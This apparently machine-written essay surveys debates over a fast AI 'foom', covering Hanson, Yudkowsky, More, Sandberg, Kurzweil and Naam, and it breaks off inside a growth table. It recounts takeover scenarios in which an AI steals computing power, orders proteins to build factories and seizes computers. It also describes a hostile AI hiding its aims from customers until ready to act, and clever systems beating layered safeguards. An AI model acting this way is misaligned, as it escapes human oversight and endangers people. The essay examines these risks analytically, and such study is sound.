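Even a large discovery gives its owner little lasting advantage if rivals can copy it. Hanson's post *Friendliness Factors* lists conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap widens when a few design choices are crucial or when each win makes the next one easier. Information leaks, shared technical standards and trade narrow it. Trade does so because a firm that buys parts from others passes some of its gains to its suppliers. Hanson believed that farming and industry had produced much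 less unequal results than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily, and he thought this was a good sign for the future.

A project that worked in secret to stop the leaks would have nothing to sell, and so no revenue with which to grow. Hanson made this argument in his 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom considers a rapid takeoff by one project likely enough to spend several hundred pages on how to control the result. The rest of the world would also be using better software to write better software, and a feedback loop that helps everyone about equally would not let one project overtake all the others.

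In his review, Hanson also questioned whether intelligence is a single thing that a project could improve. He defines it as average ability across many mental tasks. A brain does these tasks by combining many specialised parts, and he thinks an AI with the same range would need thousands of good ones. A small team would have to improve most of them at once to become much better at innovation in general. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal, and who might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Industry actually required thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

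He had made the same argument with other examples. Cities vary in how well they work, he wrote, but nobody expects a planner with the right theory of cities to make one town suddenly outgrow all the others. In a 2011 blog post, he imagined someone who discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to improve himself and then the theory, and soon makes everything around him better. The story is absurd because "better" is only a label for many separate improvements, and Hanson suspected that "intelligent" was a similar label. He debated Yudkowsky in person that year at the trading firm Jane Street, and afterwards wrote that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general would be.

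There is good reason to doubt the comparison with betterness, because people who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others, whereas nobody has found a general factor behind good cities, good health and good manners. Hanson answers that most mental tasks use many modules, so people with better modules will do better at many tasks, even if the modules vary independently. That explains the correlation, but it does not rule out a design change that would improve many modules together.

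*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book about ems that lists fifteen such objections in a single paragraph. Hanson compares a local explosion to "a super-villain comic book plot". He argues, among other things, that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research, that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware, and that a few geniuses do not produce most scientific progress. One reader complained that the cited studies offered much weaker support than Hanson's confident tone suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer on AI, thought Hanson was probably right about foom but wrong to expect ems before other forms of AI. Hall expected a feedback loop across the whole industry, in which success would attract money and talent, which would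 bring more success.

In his review of Bostrom, Hanson made an exception for brain emulations, or ems, because he could at least see a plausible way for them to produce a sudden gain. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so a project that finished the last step might gain a great deal at once. This would move existing human intelligence into machines and require no discovery about how to think.

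### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky thought that history contained two successful takeovers. The first began when a molecule started making copies of itself. Some copies contained errors, a few of those copied themselves better, and life spread across the planet. An observer who knew only the previous nine billion years could not have predicted this from any trend. The second takeover was by human brains, which can outdo the evolution of whole species that weigh a million times more. In both cases, he argued, the quality of the search for better designs mattered more than the amount of material involved.

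Yudkowsky also used human evolution to answer people who expect each gain in intelligence to be much harder than the last. He argued that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors. If improvements became exponentially harder, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it took less than ten times as long. He admitted that this version of the argument was heavily simplified.

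Hanson instead thinks human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that humans won mainly because they could share culture. Once a species can reliably pass on discoveries, its knowledge accumulates, so a small change in the brain could have had an enormous effect. But on this account, a small change in design still let one group defeat all its rivals, which is what Yudkowsky fears.

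The human precedent fits Hanson's list of factors better than it first appears. Chimpanzees could not copy the human brain or buy the use of one, so none of the humans' advantage leaked to them. So whether AI will follow the precedent depends on whether an advance in AI stays with its developer, as the brain stayed with humans, or spreads like an ordinary invention. Rival companies can hire each other's staff, read published research and steal software. But a project can keep its best system on its own machines, and a system that improves itself may find changes that no human employee could carry to a competitor.

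Yudkowsky's most important reply concerns recursion, in which a process acts on itself. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he distinguishes what a process improves from the process itself. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies but rarely changed how natural selection works, though the invention of sex was one exception. Humans still produce science and technology with much the same brain that invented farming, but progress accelerates because each invention makes others easier.

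Yudkowsky argued that an AI that understood its own code could improve the inventor as well as the tools, leaving no fixed part to slow progress. He explained Engelbart's failure the same way, since better software did not give Engelbart's team better brains. He accepted that a weak AI would gain nothing from access to its code, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being allowed to rewrite its brain. He expected this to change once an AI was clever enough to make useful alterations.

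Hanson answered that this theory of history was Yudkowsky's own invention and that the record did not support it. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the speed-ups were similar. Writing did not cause farming either, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Hanson thought industry probably grew from networks of specialists, not from a scientific way of thinking, which had appeared many times before without much effect. He also pointed out that being able to change oneself does not mean having the wisdom to do it well.

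Yudkowsky thought Hanson had read too much into his account. He said he hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation, and suggested that its main effect was to feed more people, some of whom went on to live in cities and invent writing. This concession makes his theory hard to test against economic history. But Hanson's evidence is limited too, because every case involves humans with unaltered brains, and Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens when that condition no longer holds.

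### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to put the disagreement into terms an economist could use. He proposed that the quantity that matters is the return on cognitive reinvestment in the feedback loop behind a hard takeoff. He called it *k*, a letter taken from nuclear physics, and described three possibilities.

- If *k* is below 1, the process fizzles. Suppose *w* units of mental work bring a gain of only log(*w*). Reinvesting that gain brings the total to log(*w* + log(*w*)). When *w* is a million, with logarithms to base 2, the first gain is about 20 and the second step adds only about 0.00003.
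- If *k* is slightly above 1, growth is steady and exponential, as in the world economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed that the description was fair.
- If *k* is well above 1 on short timescales, the AI's intelligence explodes.

He illustrated these with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its *k* was 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes. The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could control the reaction because he understood atoms. Someone who had only watched the instruments and kept adding uranium might have destroyed the building. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but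 the example shows why he distrusts a growth curve when nobody knows the mechanism behind it.

For an AI, the delayed part of the process is anything that has to wait for the outside world, such as a new chip factory. An AI could avoid the wait by rewriting its software or by moving onto existing computers, which researchers call a hardware overhang when many are available. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI buys or steals access to orders of magnitude more computing power. This makes it clever enough to design proteins, which it orders from commercial laboratories, some of which can deliver within three days. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories that make faster processors.

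This scenario answers part of Hanson's case. A project that can take what it needs does not have to earn revenue, and it can stop depending on suppliers once it has its own factories. Yudkowsky had also argued in 2008 that an AI that seized poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs, so being first would matter more than it does with an idea that anyone can copy.

But a whole economy of AIs could have a high *k* as easily as one project could. Predicting foom also means assuming that most of the gains stay inside the project that made them and that the project loses little by working alone. The part about stealing computers also assumes that the AI is already better at theft than everyone else, with the help of their own AIs, is at preventing it.

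Hanson's growth forecast creates a difficulty for his argument. Suppose rivals take three months to copy a leader's advances. If capability doubles every 15 years, the leader is only about 1% ahead. If it doubles every two weeks, three months contain six and a half doublings, and the leader is about 90 times as capable as its nearest rival. Leaks would prevent this only if they also became much faster. They might, since rivals would have AIs to help them copy, but the speed at which human engineers have copied one another is a poor guide. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that few people now find an overnight foom plausible, though a takeoff over months remains possible. By this arithmetic, a takeoff over months could still make a modest lead decisive.

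### Trends and causes

These arguments reflected a deeper disagreement between the two men about how to reason about something new. Hanson said that he mostly applied standard ideas about economic growth, which other researchers had tested on many cases, and that Yudkowsky relied on ideas of his own.

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky granted that past cases are the best guide to familiar projects, where planners are usually too optimistic. For something unprecedented, he thought people would only argue about which past cases were similar. He thought they should instead look at the causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence was lopsided. His example was Moore's Law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend, so he saw no reason to expect the same rate from minds that think a million times faster. He said progress should speed up but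 would not predict by how much. Hanson replied that he saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that his own sequence of growth modes would *not* continue roughly as before.

Liron Shapira, who later interviewed Goertzel, took up this objection in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* in 2023. Hanson had just restated his view that the next economic transition would probably last about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal an AI whose goals had gone wrong. Shapira asked whether a single enormous nuclear bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. He argued that people would answer by working out the effects of the explosion, not by calling a disaster lasting minutes unlikely because past economic transitions took much longer. He suspected that people can tell which trends are relevant only after they have worked out the causes, in which case the trends add little.

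Shapira is right that the growth modes cannot rule out a sudden catastrophe. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, the economy grows at about 5% a year until everyone abruptly dies, so ordinary growth figures before then would fit his view as well as Hanson's. The forecast also depends on which trend is extended. On the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the guests said that extending the trend in the share of the economy that AI has automated, as Hanson likes to do, would put full automation centuries away. The guests preferred to count the main abilities that AI still lacked. In 1998 Hanson's own trends pointed to a date within 50 years or so, and in 2023 they pointed to the next few centuries.

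Besides the growth modes, Hanson's case against a local explosion rests on leaks, trade and the need for many small innovations. Shapira answered these points more briefly. Hanson said that a successful project would have to keep its innovation from rivals and manage a vast organisation without the usual internal problems. Shapira replied that a superintelligence could build its own economy and would be powerful enough to coordinate itself easily. A comment under the essay, apparently from Hanson, objected that this assumes what Shapira needed to prove. An AI becomes that powerful only after it has pulled far ahead, so its later powers cannot explain why its owners and rivals failed to notice or stop its early growth.

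Another reader offered an explanation that doesn't require superintelligence. Developers had no good measure of which abilities in a model were dangerous and no mechanism to halt training when those abilities appeared. Many did not believe in sudden jumps, so they had little reason to look for one. Hanson's commenter answered that businesses watch their revenue closely and would investigate if customers became unhappy. That would catch many faults, but the reader saw no reason for a hostile AI to upset customers before it was ready to act.

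Shapira afterwards debated Hanson on his podcast, hoping to produce the authoritative sequel to the 2008 exchange. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he described Hanson's position as made up of many connected claims, unlike the compact positions of most of his guests.

### When to start work on safety

When people should work on AI safety depends on whether they expect foom. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson called the case for early work "perfectly plausible" for anyone who believes in foom. If AI arrives all at once, in one place, and cannot be corrected afterward, people must act before it arrives, and because they don't know the date, they must act now. If the average wait is two centuries and the breakthrough is equally likely to come in any year, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year, which he thought high enough to justify doing something. If progress instead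 consists of many small steps, AI might arrive 10% earlier or later than expected, but it will not be a complete surprise.

Hanson expected the second pattern and thought AI was probably at least a century away, so he advised most people to save their resources until there were actual systems to study. He said someone in the year 1000 could have done nothing useful about nuclear war or addiction to social media. He also worried that too many early warnings would teach the public to ignore later ones. But in 2008 he had agreed that some people should be working on friendly AI, and in 2019 he still thought futurists should study each scenario roughly in proportion to its probability, with extra weight for extreme consequences. Someone who gives foom a chance of slightly under 1% can support a small research programme on those grounds without accepting that everyone else must wait for it to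 succeed.

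## Extropian objections to putting Friendly AI first

Like Hanson, Max More doubted that AI would bring a sudden break, but for different reasons. Other members of the Extropians' mailing list objected to the idea of Friendly AI itself. Some thought people could never hold a smarter mind to goals they had set, and some thought doing so would enslave it. Others wanted to enhance human beings first, or feared any plan that left one project in charge of the future. Some of the critics' objections contradict each other.

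### More's surge

In September 1998 Hanson led a list discussion of Vernor Vinge's prediction of a Singularity. In an essay for a companion collection, *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), More wrote that he was sure people would eventually build human-level AI, but doubted that far greater intelligence would follow at once or change everything within weeks.

More pointed out that speeding up a mind does not make it deeper. He repeated Vinge's remark that a very fast-thinking dog still cannot play chess. A fast human-level AI would still have a limited imagination and would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Human scientists have not worked out how to produce anything smarter than themselves, so he saw no reason why human-level AIs should do it quickly. He thought enormous gains might take years, decades or even centuries.

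More expected institutions to slow the effects of a superintelligence, even if it appeared suddenly. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough to become noticeably more productive. More therefore thought a few superintelligences would make little difference to the world economy. He thought they would most likely come from a closer integration of people and machines, which could spread quickly and speed up change, but he concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He still preferred the idea of a surge in his 2002 debate with Ray Kurzweil.

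Yudkowsky, however, had published a calculation in which computer speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson criticised it in one of the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998). It supposes that computers as clever as people take over the design of computers and need two years to double their own speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. In ordinary exponential growth, a quantity doubles at a fixed interval and so remains finite at every date. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes More drawing this contrast and describing a literal Singularity as "an infinite rate of change in a finite amount of time".

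Hanson replied that the number of people designing computers had grown over half a century without a matching fall in the doubling time, though he asked whether anyone had the figures. Yudkowsky said he had meant the calculation as an illustration of feedback, not a technical argument. He still claimed that, with as much computing power as a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a transhuman AI running within five years. He expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after that.

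More wrote that physical change would take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics came before superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, writing in the same collection, thought that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. If Bostrom was right, it could remove some of the delays More's forecast relied on, although it might still have to wait for experiments.

Yudkowsky also had an answer that did not depend on a sudden takeoff being likely. In October 2000 he wrote that Goertzel, who then expected AI to improve slowly within a human economy, might at least agree to "overdesign" for a faster rise. A safety design that works in a fast takeoff should also work in a slow one, but the reverse may not be true. This is a good reason to do safety research early, but a weaker reason to delay AI until the research succeeds, because delay has its own drawbacks.

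More returned to the subject in two 2025 essays in *Extropic Thoughts*, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity". In a passage one reader quoted, he asked whether people could keep accelerating change but avoid an intelligence explosion. He still doubted that an explosion would happen, but he had also come to treat it as something people might want to prevent.

### Holding a smarter mind to its goals

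John K. Clark, a regular on the list, expected faster change than Hanson did. When Hanson stressed that AI would need many small insights, Clark asked what would happen if it needed a billion of them but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Yet Clark did not conclude that Friendly AI had to come first, arguing that people could not constrain a mind much smarter than themselves and that trying to do so meant attempting to make a slave.

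Others on the list also thought control was impossible. When J. R. Molloy wrote in September 2000 that a robot was his because he had bought it, Eugene Leitl answered, "How can you own something which is significantly smarter than you?" In January 2001 another poster wrote that a controllable AI would be good for sorting rubbish and driving cars, but that "a useful AI is uncontrollable".

Yudkowsky agreed that people could not control a much smarter mind. In December 1999 he wrote that he could do basically nothing to keep down a mind with 16 times the processing power of a human and four times the intelligence of the cleverest person on the list. But he did not think that Friendliness depended on control. Replying to the January 2001 post, he pointed out that Gandhi and Martin Luther King were altruistic without being docile or controllable.

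Yudkowsky answered the charge of slavery in *Ghosts in the Machine*, which argues that a computer contains no ghost that reads its instructions and decides whether it likes them, though people often imagine one. "The program is the AI," he wrote. On this view, builders choose a mind's goals when they make it, so they are not restraining a mind that already wants something else. He also warned that a program will not necessarily do what its author wanted, which is why he thought the choice of goals so dangerous.

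Yudkowsky had held nearly the opposite view in 1998. In his contribution to the Vinge collection, he called it a "hideously bad idea" to give an AI arbitrary goals, and said nobody should try to control one except with truthful logic. Bostrom, another contributor, wrote by contrast that a superintelligence would keep its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. He thought people who expected it to rebel in favour of some worthier purpose were projecting human psychology onto it. He wrote that a machine could be devoted to making park benches, though it was hard to see why anyone would build one that was.

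The ghost argument answers the claim that a Friendly AI must secretly want something else. It does not settle whether creating a mind that wants to serve is right, but the comparison with Gandhi suggests that Yudkowsky was not aiming for a servant. The argument also applies best when programmers write the goals themselves. Developers who train a neural network may have to correct unchosen tendencies the network has already picked up, which is closer to the situation the critics had in mind.

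In June 2007 the list debated Clark's claim that emotions evolved before intelligence. If the two go together, a very intelligent AI might have strong feelings about its position. Lee Corbin said he had once agreed with Clark because card-game experiments by the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues seemed to show that people need some emotion to think at their best. Stathis Papaioannou (2007), in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, quoted the research, whose title describes people making good decisions before they know which strategy is best. A B (2007), another poster, replied that even an insect has some intelligence, so intelligence must have come first. The experiments tested human brains, so they give little reason to think that a machine built differently would need emotions or resent its goals.

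Russell Wallace (2007), in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, thought both sides imagined AI as too human. An F-22 fighter flies much faster than a bird, but it cannot feed, repair or reproduce itself, and engineers have no practical reason to make it do so. Wallace expected AI to be just as uneven. He argued that a program is intelligent only at particular jobs, so intelligence should be written as *intelligence(program, job)* rather than *intelligence(program)*. Because people supply the jobs, AI would remain an extension of the human mind, with no will of its own. He therefore thought that asking whether it would be Friendly made no more sense than asking whether it would have a beard.

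Wallace was right that a machine can be superb at one task and useless at another. However, his conclusion holds only if engineers have no use for machines that pursue goals by themselves, but customers will pay for a program that can finish a long job without help. Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work on a coding project for 30 hours. People still choose such a system's tasks, as Wallace expected, but they let it make more and more of the decisions. Clark himself was encouraged by the model's low rate of misaligned behaviour, and he largely agreed with Goertzel's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares.

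Some Extropians expected humans to keep control of AI. In a November 2000 exchange, one poster was relieved to hear that someone at the Singularity Institute was at least thinking about safety, and did not want to leave humanity at the mercy of the first AI. Another replied that humans were in control and would probably stay there, if necessary by merging with the latest AIs. He predicted, "The first generation AI will probably be a slave, at least at first," and saw this as a reason not to worry.

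### One AI in charge

One poster in the September 2000 thread argued, without relying on claims about a machine's feelings, that whatever makes an AI powerful also makes it less friendly. The poster assumed that computation has physical limits and that evolution will continue wherever things copy themselves imperfectly and compete for limited resources. If AIs copy themselves with small errors, those that spend resources on human welfare may lose out to those that spend everything on growth.

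Yudkowsky had written in 1998 that a superintelligence would override anything evolution dictated. But to do this for everyone, it would have to stop dangerous competitors from appearing. He had discussed such an AI, called "SysOp" (system operator), which would run the world's infrastructure and prevent its inhabitants from harming one another. His answer to the evolutionary objection therefore led to a single power over everybody, the outcome that libertarians on the list disliked most.

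Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 collection, wanted a "free-market Society of Mind", in which many agents with different goals would coordinate without coercion. He feared the alternative, a lopsided and fragile "super-Borg", named after the collective mind in *Star Trek*. He urged people to work on contract theory, secure communication and systems of many interacting agents. This programme also aimed to make the future safe, but it did not require any one builder to find the correct goals.

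In the same collection, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later worked at Oxford, doubted that anyone could achieve such dominance. The owner of a technology would have to be unstoppable, detect every rival project, stay far enough ahead to prevent it, and be willing to act even against desperate people who might retaliate irrationally. The United States had not managed this with nuclear weapons. Sandberg also thought that a group able to develop indefinitely without outside help would need specialists in so many fields that it would have to be at least the size of a small nation.

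His example leaves out self-improvement, the feature that worried Yudkowsky, since a bomb cannot design a better bomb. An AI might also supply its own specialists by copying itself. But Sandberg's requirements show how much a project would have to achieve before it could rule the world, and they apply equally to a well-meaning SysOp and a hostile one.

Yudkowsky answered the charge that he was planning everyone's future with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal to take an AI's goals from humanity as a whole rather than from its programmers. He also thought many AIs could be as dangerous as one. In the debate *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, the computer scientist Mark Miller disagreed with him and argued for decentralising power and preserving human institutions as AI developed. A central AI that misunderstood humanity would have no rival to correct it, but AIs that check one another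 would protect people only if some of them had a reason to.

### Enhancing people first

Many transhumanists preferred to raise human intelligence before, or instead of, building a separate superior mind. Max More looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself. A person who gradually became smarter would start with human values, so nobody would have to write them down.

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought this route more dangerous than AI. He predicted that the first enhanced humans would disrupt society for up to a generation and bring a threat of nanotechnological war, and that going straight to AI would avoid both. He now thinks AI is more dangerous. He explained why at the online debate with More, Sandberg and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More on 9 January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the recording, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). He said that many humans start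 out friendly and that others can check whether making them smarter has worked, but that nobody can tell whether a young AI that says the right things will stay on humanity's side once it is much smarter.

He even sketched a procedure in which about a hundred extremely cautious people would become uploads. They would modify one member of the group, watch what happened, and continue step by step until they were clever enough to solve the alignment problem. Mindplex reports that he remained sceptical when others proposed merging with AI. The two accounts are compatible, because a merger requires someone to build a powerful AI first.

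### More's 2023 essay and Wood's reply

More argued against AI pessimism in his 2023 essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". He applied his Proactionary Principle, presuming in favour of the freedom to innovate and then asking what precautions are reasonable. The futurist David Wood (2023) replied in *The rise of AI* that More had offered only two choices, to stop advanced AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. Wood wanted a third option, to develop AI responsibly by studying the dangers and finding ways to avoid them.

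In a comment on 26 June, More answered that he had never proposed rushing ahead without safety measures. In his essay, he had proposed holding makers and users of AI liable for harm through existing law, including product recalls, contracts and compulsory payment for damage. He wrote that if he had thought in Wood's two categories, he would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability. He was right that his position was more moderate than Wood had suggested.

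They also disagreed about how to calculate the risk. More had cited a list by the writer Rohit Krishnan of eight things that must all be true before AI becomes a catastrophe. It must have real intelligence, act as an agent, be able to affect the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all eight would be 1 in 256, but if each had a 90% chance, it would be 43%. The method is therefore reassuring only to someone who already doubts several of the conditions. The conditions also aren't independent, because an AI that improves itself is more likely to escape control.

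Wood objected that AI can cause a catastrophe in many ways. Someone might hack or misconfigure it, it might face a situation its makers had not foreseen, or several AIs might interact badly. He said the probabilities of these routes should be added. If four independent routes each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Both men were partly right, since one multiplies the probabilities of the conditions within each route and then combines the routes. More admitted that he had been uneasy about multiplying. He said he had ended up presenting his list as obstacles to one particular AI doom scenario, and that Wood's method made sense for the full range of risks.

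They remained further apart on regulation. Wood distinguished local harm, from which people can learn, from global ruin, which calls for much stricter rules. More thought that regulators rarely behave as their designers intend. He cited the capture of agencies by the industries they oversee, and the American nuclear regulator as an example of harmful caution. He also opposed a central department of AI. His examples are relevant, but liability, his preferred remedy, is least adequate for the global ruin that most concerned Wood. It can compensate the victims of a faulty product, but nobody can sue after human extinction. Liability would have to deter developers in advance, and a company that can lose no more than its own assets has too little reason to avoid a much larger loss.

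### Layers or near-certainty

At the January 2026 debate, Sandberg and others defended the "Swiss cheese" model of safety. Each safeguard has holes, but a danger gets through only when the holes in all of them line up. If five independent safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous failures, only one failure in 100,000 gets past all five. But over 100,000 such failures, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Stellar Moments reports that Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail, and asked whether people could build enough of them.

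Yudkowsky rejected layered safeguards for superintelligence because a clever opponent looks for holes that line up, so the safeguards would not fail independently. He also thought that reading an AI's thoughts would not save people. He compared it to playing against an alien whose mind one has learned to read, but who is already smarter and still getting smarter. Layers are more convincing as protection against the weaker systems that people might use to build weapons or attack computers, and Sandberg regarded malicious users as the more concrete near-term danger.

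Yudkowsky's main objection was to "black boxes", systems whose inner workings nobody understands. Mindplex's reporter answered that every complex mind is partly a black box, including other people. That is true, but people have a common biology and roughly equal power, and humans and a superintelligence would have neither. Yudkowsky's scenario struck More as a compelling story but not a proof, and he asked why many AIs with different origins and training should all turn against humanity. In reply to a related point, Yudkowsky said that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would treat people much as an AI with one goal would. By the same reasoning, many AIs with quite different goals could still threaten people if none of the goals included human welfare, but this does not show that training will leave human welfare out.

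Vita-More revived the slavery objection in a milder form by proposing "bilateral alignment", in which people would give some weight to AIs' preferences instead of only demanding obedience. Her Human+ AI Project also accuses Yudkowsky of treating a possibility as inevitable and using metaphors that leave out oversight and feedback. Giving AIs some of what they want may make cooperation more attractive to them, but only while they still need something from people.

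More also argued that a real ban on AI would require a worldwide authoritarian regime, which would itself be a grave threat to human freedom. Yudkowsky relied on his proposed treaty between the United States and China. Sandberg agreed that treaties have more force than people suppose, but pointed out that nuclear weapons need huge enrichment plants, whereas AI is becoming smaller and more efficient. Inspectors would have to watch more ordinary computers as dangerous systems came to need less hardware.

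## Kurzweil and Naam: a Singularity without a sudden takeover

Ray Kurzweil and Ramez Naam both think people can build machines more intelligent than themselves, and both are optimistic about the result. Neither expects the machines to seize control, but their reasons are nearly opposite. Kurzweil thinks progress will be fast enough to transform people along with their computers. Naam thinks it will be much slower than the pessimists fear, because each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder to achieve.

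### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil's main answer to the danger of AI is that AI will become part of us. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the sequel to his 2005 book, still gives 2045 as the date of the Singularity. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report on his predictions, describes the stages. People have already begun to merge with their technology, because their messages, photographs and videos record how they think and talk. By about the end of the 2020s, these records could be used to simulate particular people. In the 2030s, brain–computer interfaces would bring artificial components into people's decisions. The most important step would be nanorobots that enter the brain through its capillaries and link it to computers, making people a million times more intelligent by 2045. Kurzweil still stood by this forecast in September 2026, according to ma.hu's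 *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

Kurzweil discussed the danger more directly in "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence", an essay that TIME published on 19 December 2014, after the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned about AI. He pointed out that one or two billion people already had AI in their hands, whereas in films a few people usually fight over "the AI", or the AI fights everyone. He expected future conflicts to be between groups of people who all used AI.

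Kurzweil also used biotechnology as a model in the essay. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. He wrote that the field had gone 39 years without a significant problem, and he thought AI researchers had time to develop standards of their own.

Asilomar is an awkward example for Kurzweil. Before the meeting, the biologists had voluntarily put off the experiments that worried them most, and they resumed only under rules that required stricter containment for riskier work. This was a small version of the exception proposed for AI. The biologists also knew how to contain a bacterium, for instance by using weakened strains that could not survive outside the laboratory. Nobody knows how to weaken a superintelligence like this without losing the benefits of its intelligence. In a later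 piece for TIME on AI safety, Kurzweil conceded that an AI general enough to stop an attack could also help someone carry one out.

The merger may also come too late. Kurzweil expects AI to match people in 2029, 16 years before the merger is complete. If computers became 100 times faster every decade, an AI that just matched a person in 2029 would run about 1,600 times as fast by 2045, even with no improvement to its software. Brain implants would need medical trials and would have to be fitted one person at a time, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy a program immediately. Kurzweil can answer that the merger is gradual and that the first implants will come well before 2045. But people would still have to control AI for years after it matched them, and the pessimists doubt that they could.

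Even a merger that came in time would not settle the machines' goals. If a merged mind is a million times more intelligent than the original person, and the brain inside it has barely changed, the machine does nearly all the thinking, so whether the new mind still cares about what the person cared about depends on the machine's goals. The plan also relies on advanced nanotechnology, the first technology that made Yudkowsky fear for humanity's survival.

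A single company can control an AI that a billion people use, because it can train the AI, run it on its own computers and alter it overnight for everyone. The users may also be relying on copies of one system, which would expose them all to the same fault. Kurzweil's point would be stronger if people had different AIs that they could inspect and change for themselves, which is closer to what Goertzel wants.

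### Naam's shrinking gains

Naam writes novels about neural implants and uploaded brains and has taught at Singularity University, so people often assume that he expects a Singularity soon. He corrected them in two 2014 guest essays on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he accepted that people could build or upload digital minds, but called a hard takeoff "almost certainly wrong".

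He argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Chemists have used computers since the 1950s, and by 2014 a dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than it had then. Yet exact calculations were still impractical for anything with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximations took time proportional to the square of the problem's size, so doubling the size quadrupled the time.

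Naam then supposed that designing a mind is also an *N*² problem. A team with an intelligence of 1 would then need 2² = 4 units of work to build an AI with an intelligence of 2. The AI works twice as fast as the team, so in the same time it can do 8 units and build a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83, a gain of about 40%. The successor can do 11.3 units and build an AI with an intelligence of 3.36, a gain of 19%. The gains continue to shrink, and intelligence never passes 4, twice that of the first AI.

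In the original version of the essay, Naam divided by √2 instead of multiplying and concluded that the AI's successor would be only 70% as intelligent as its maker. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI could do better by copying itself. This objection doesn't apply to the corrected version.

Naam's second essay included a graph by a reader, Paul Baumbart, who had tried other levels of difficulty. He found runaway growth in intelligence only when difficulty rose in proportion to intelligence, or very nearly so. But a limit can be extremely high. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as *N*^*q*, the same calculation gives a limit of 2^(*q*/(*q* − 1)), which is 4 when *q* is 2 and 2,048 when *q* is 1.1. Gwern pointed out more generally that nobody had claimed intelligence must grow forever for the Singularity to matter; it only has to end up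 far above the human level.

### Growth under rising difficulty

Naam's calculation makes every AI design its successor from scratch in a fixed period. In practice, engineers keep the work of their predecessors and add to it. A simple equation can allow for this. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to intelligence *I*, and the difficulty of adding the next unit grows as *I*^*p*. Progress is speed divided by difficulty:

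d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I* / *I*^*p* = *c* · *I*^(1 − *p*)

Here *t* is time and *c* is a constant. If *p* is 0, this becomes d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and intelligence grows exponentially from its starting value *I*₀ as *I*₀e^(*ct*). For any other *p*, multiplying both sides by *I*^(*p* − 1) and integrating gives:

*I*^*p* = *I*₀^*p* + *pct*

When *p* is 1, the equation becomes *I* = *I*₀ + *ct*, a straight line. When *p* is 2, it becomes *I*² = *I*₀² + 2*ct*, so in the long run intelligence grows in proportion to the square root of time. A negative *p* means that each unit is easier to add than the last. The right-hand side then falls over time and reaches zero on a definite date, when *I* becomes infinite. A finite-time explosion therefore requires a negative *p*.

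The table starts each case at an intelligence of 1 and sets *c* to 1 per year.

| *p* | Formula for *I* | After 10 years | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/(1 − *t*) | infinite after 1 year | just under 1 year |
| 0 | e^*t* | about 22,000 | 4.6 years |
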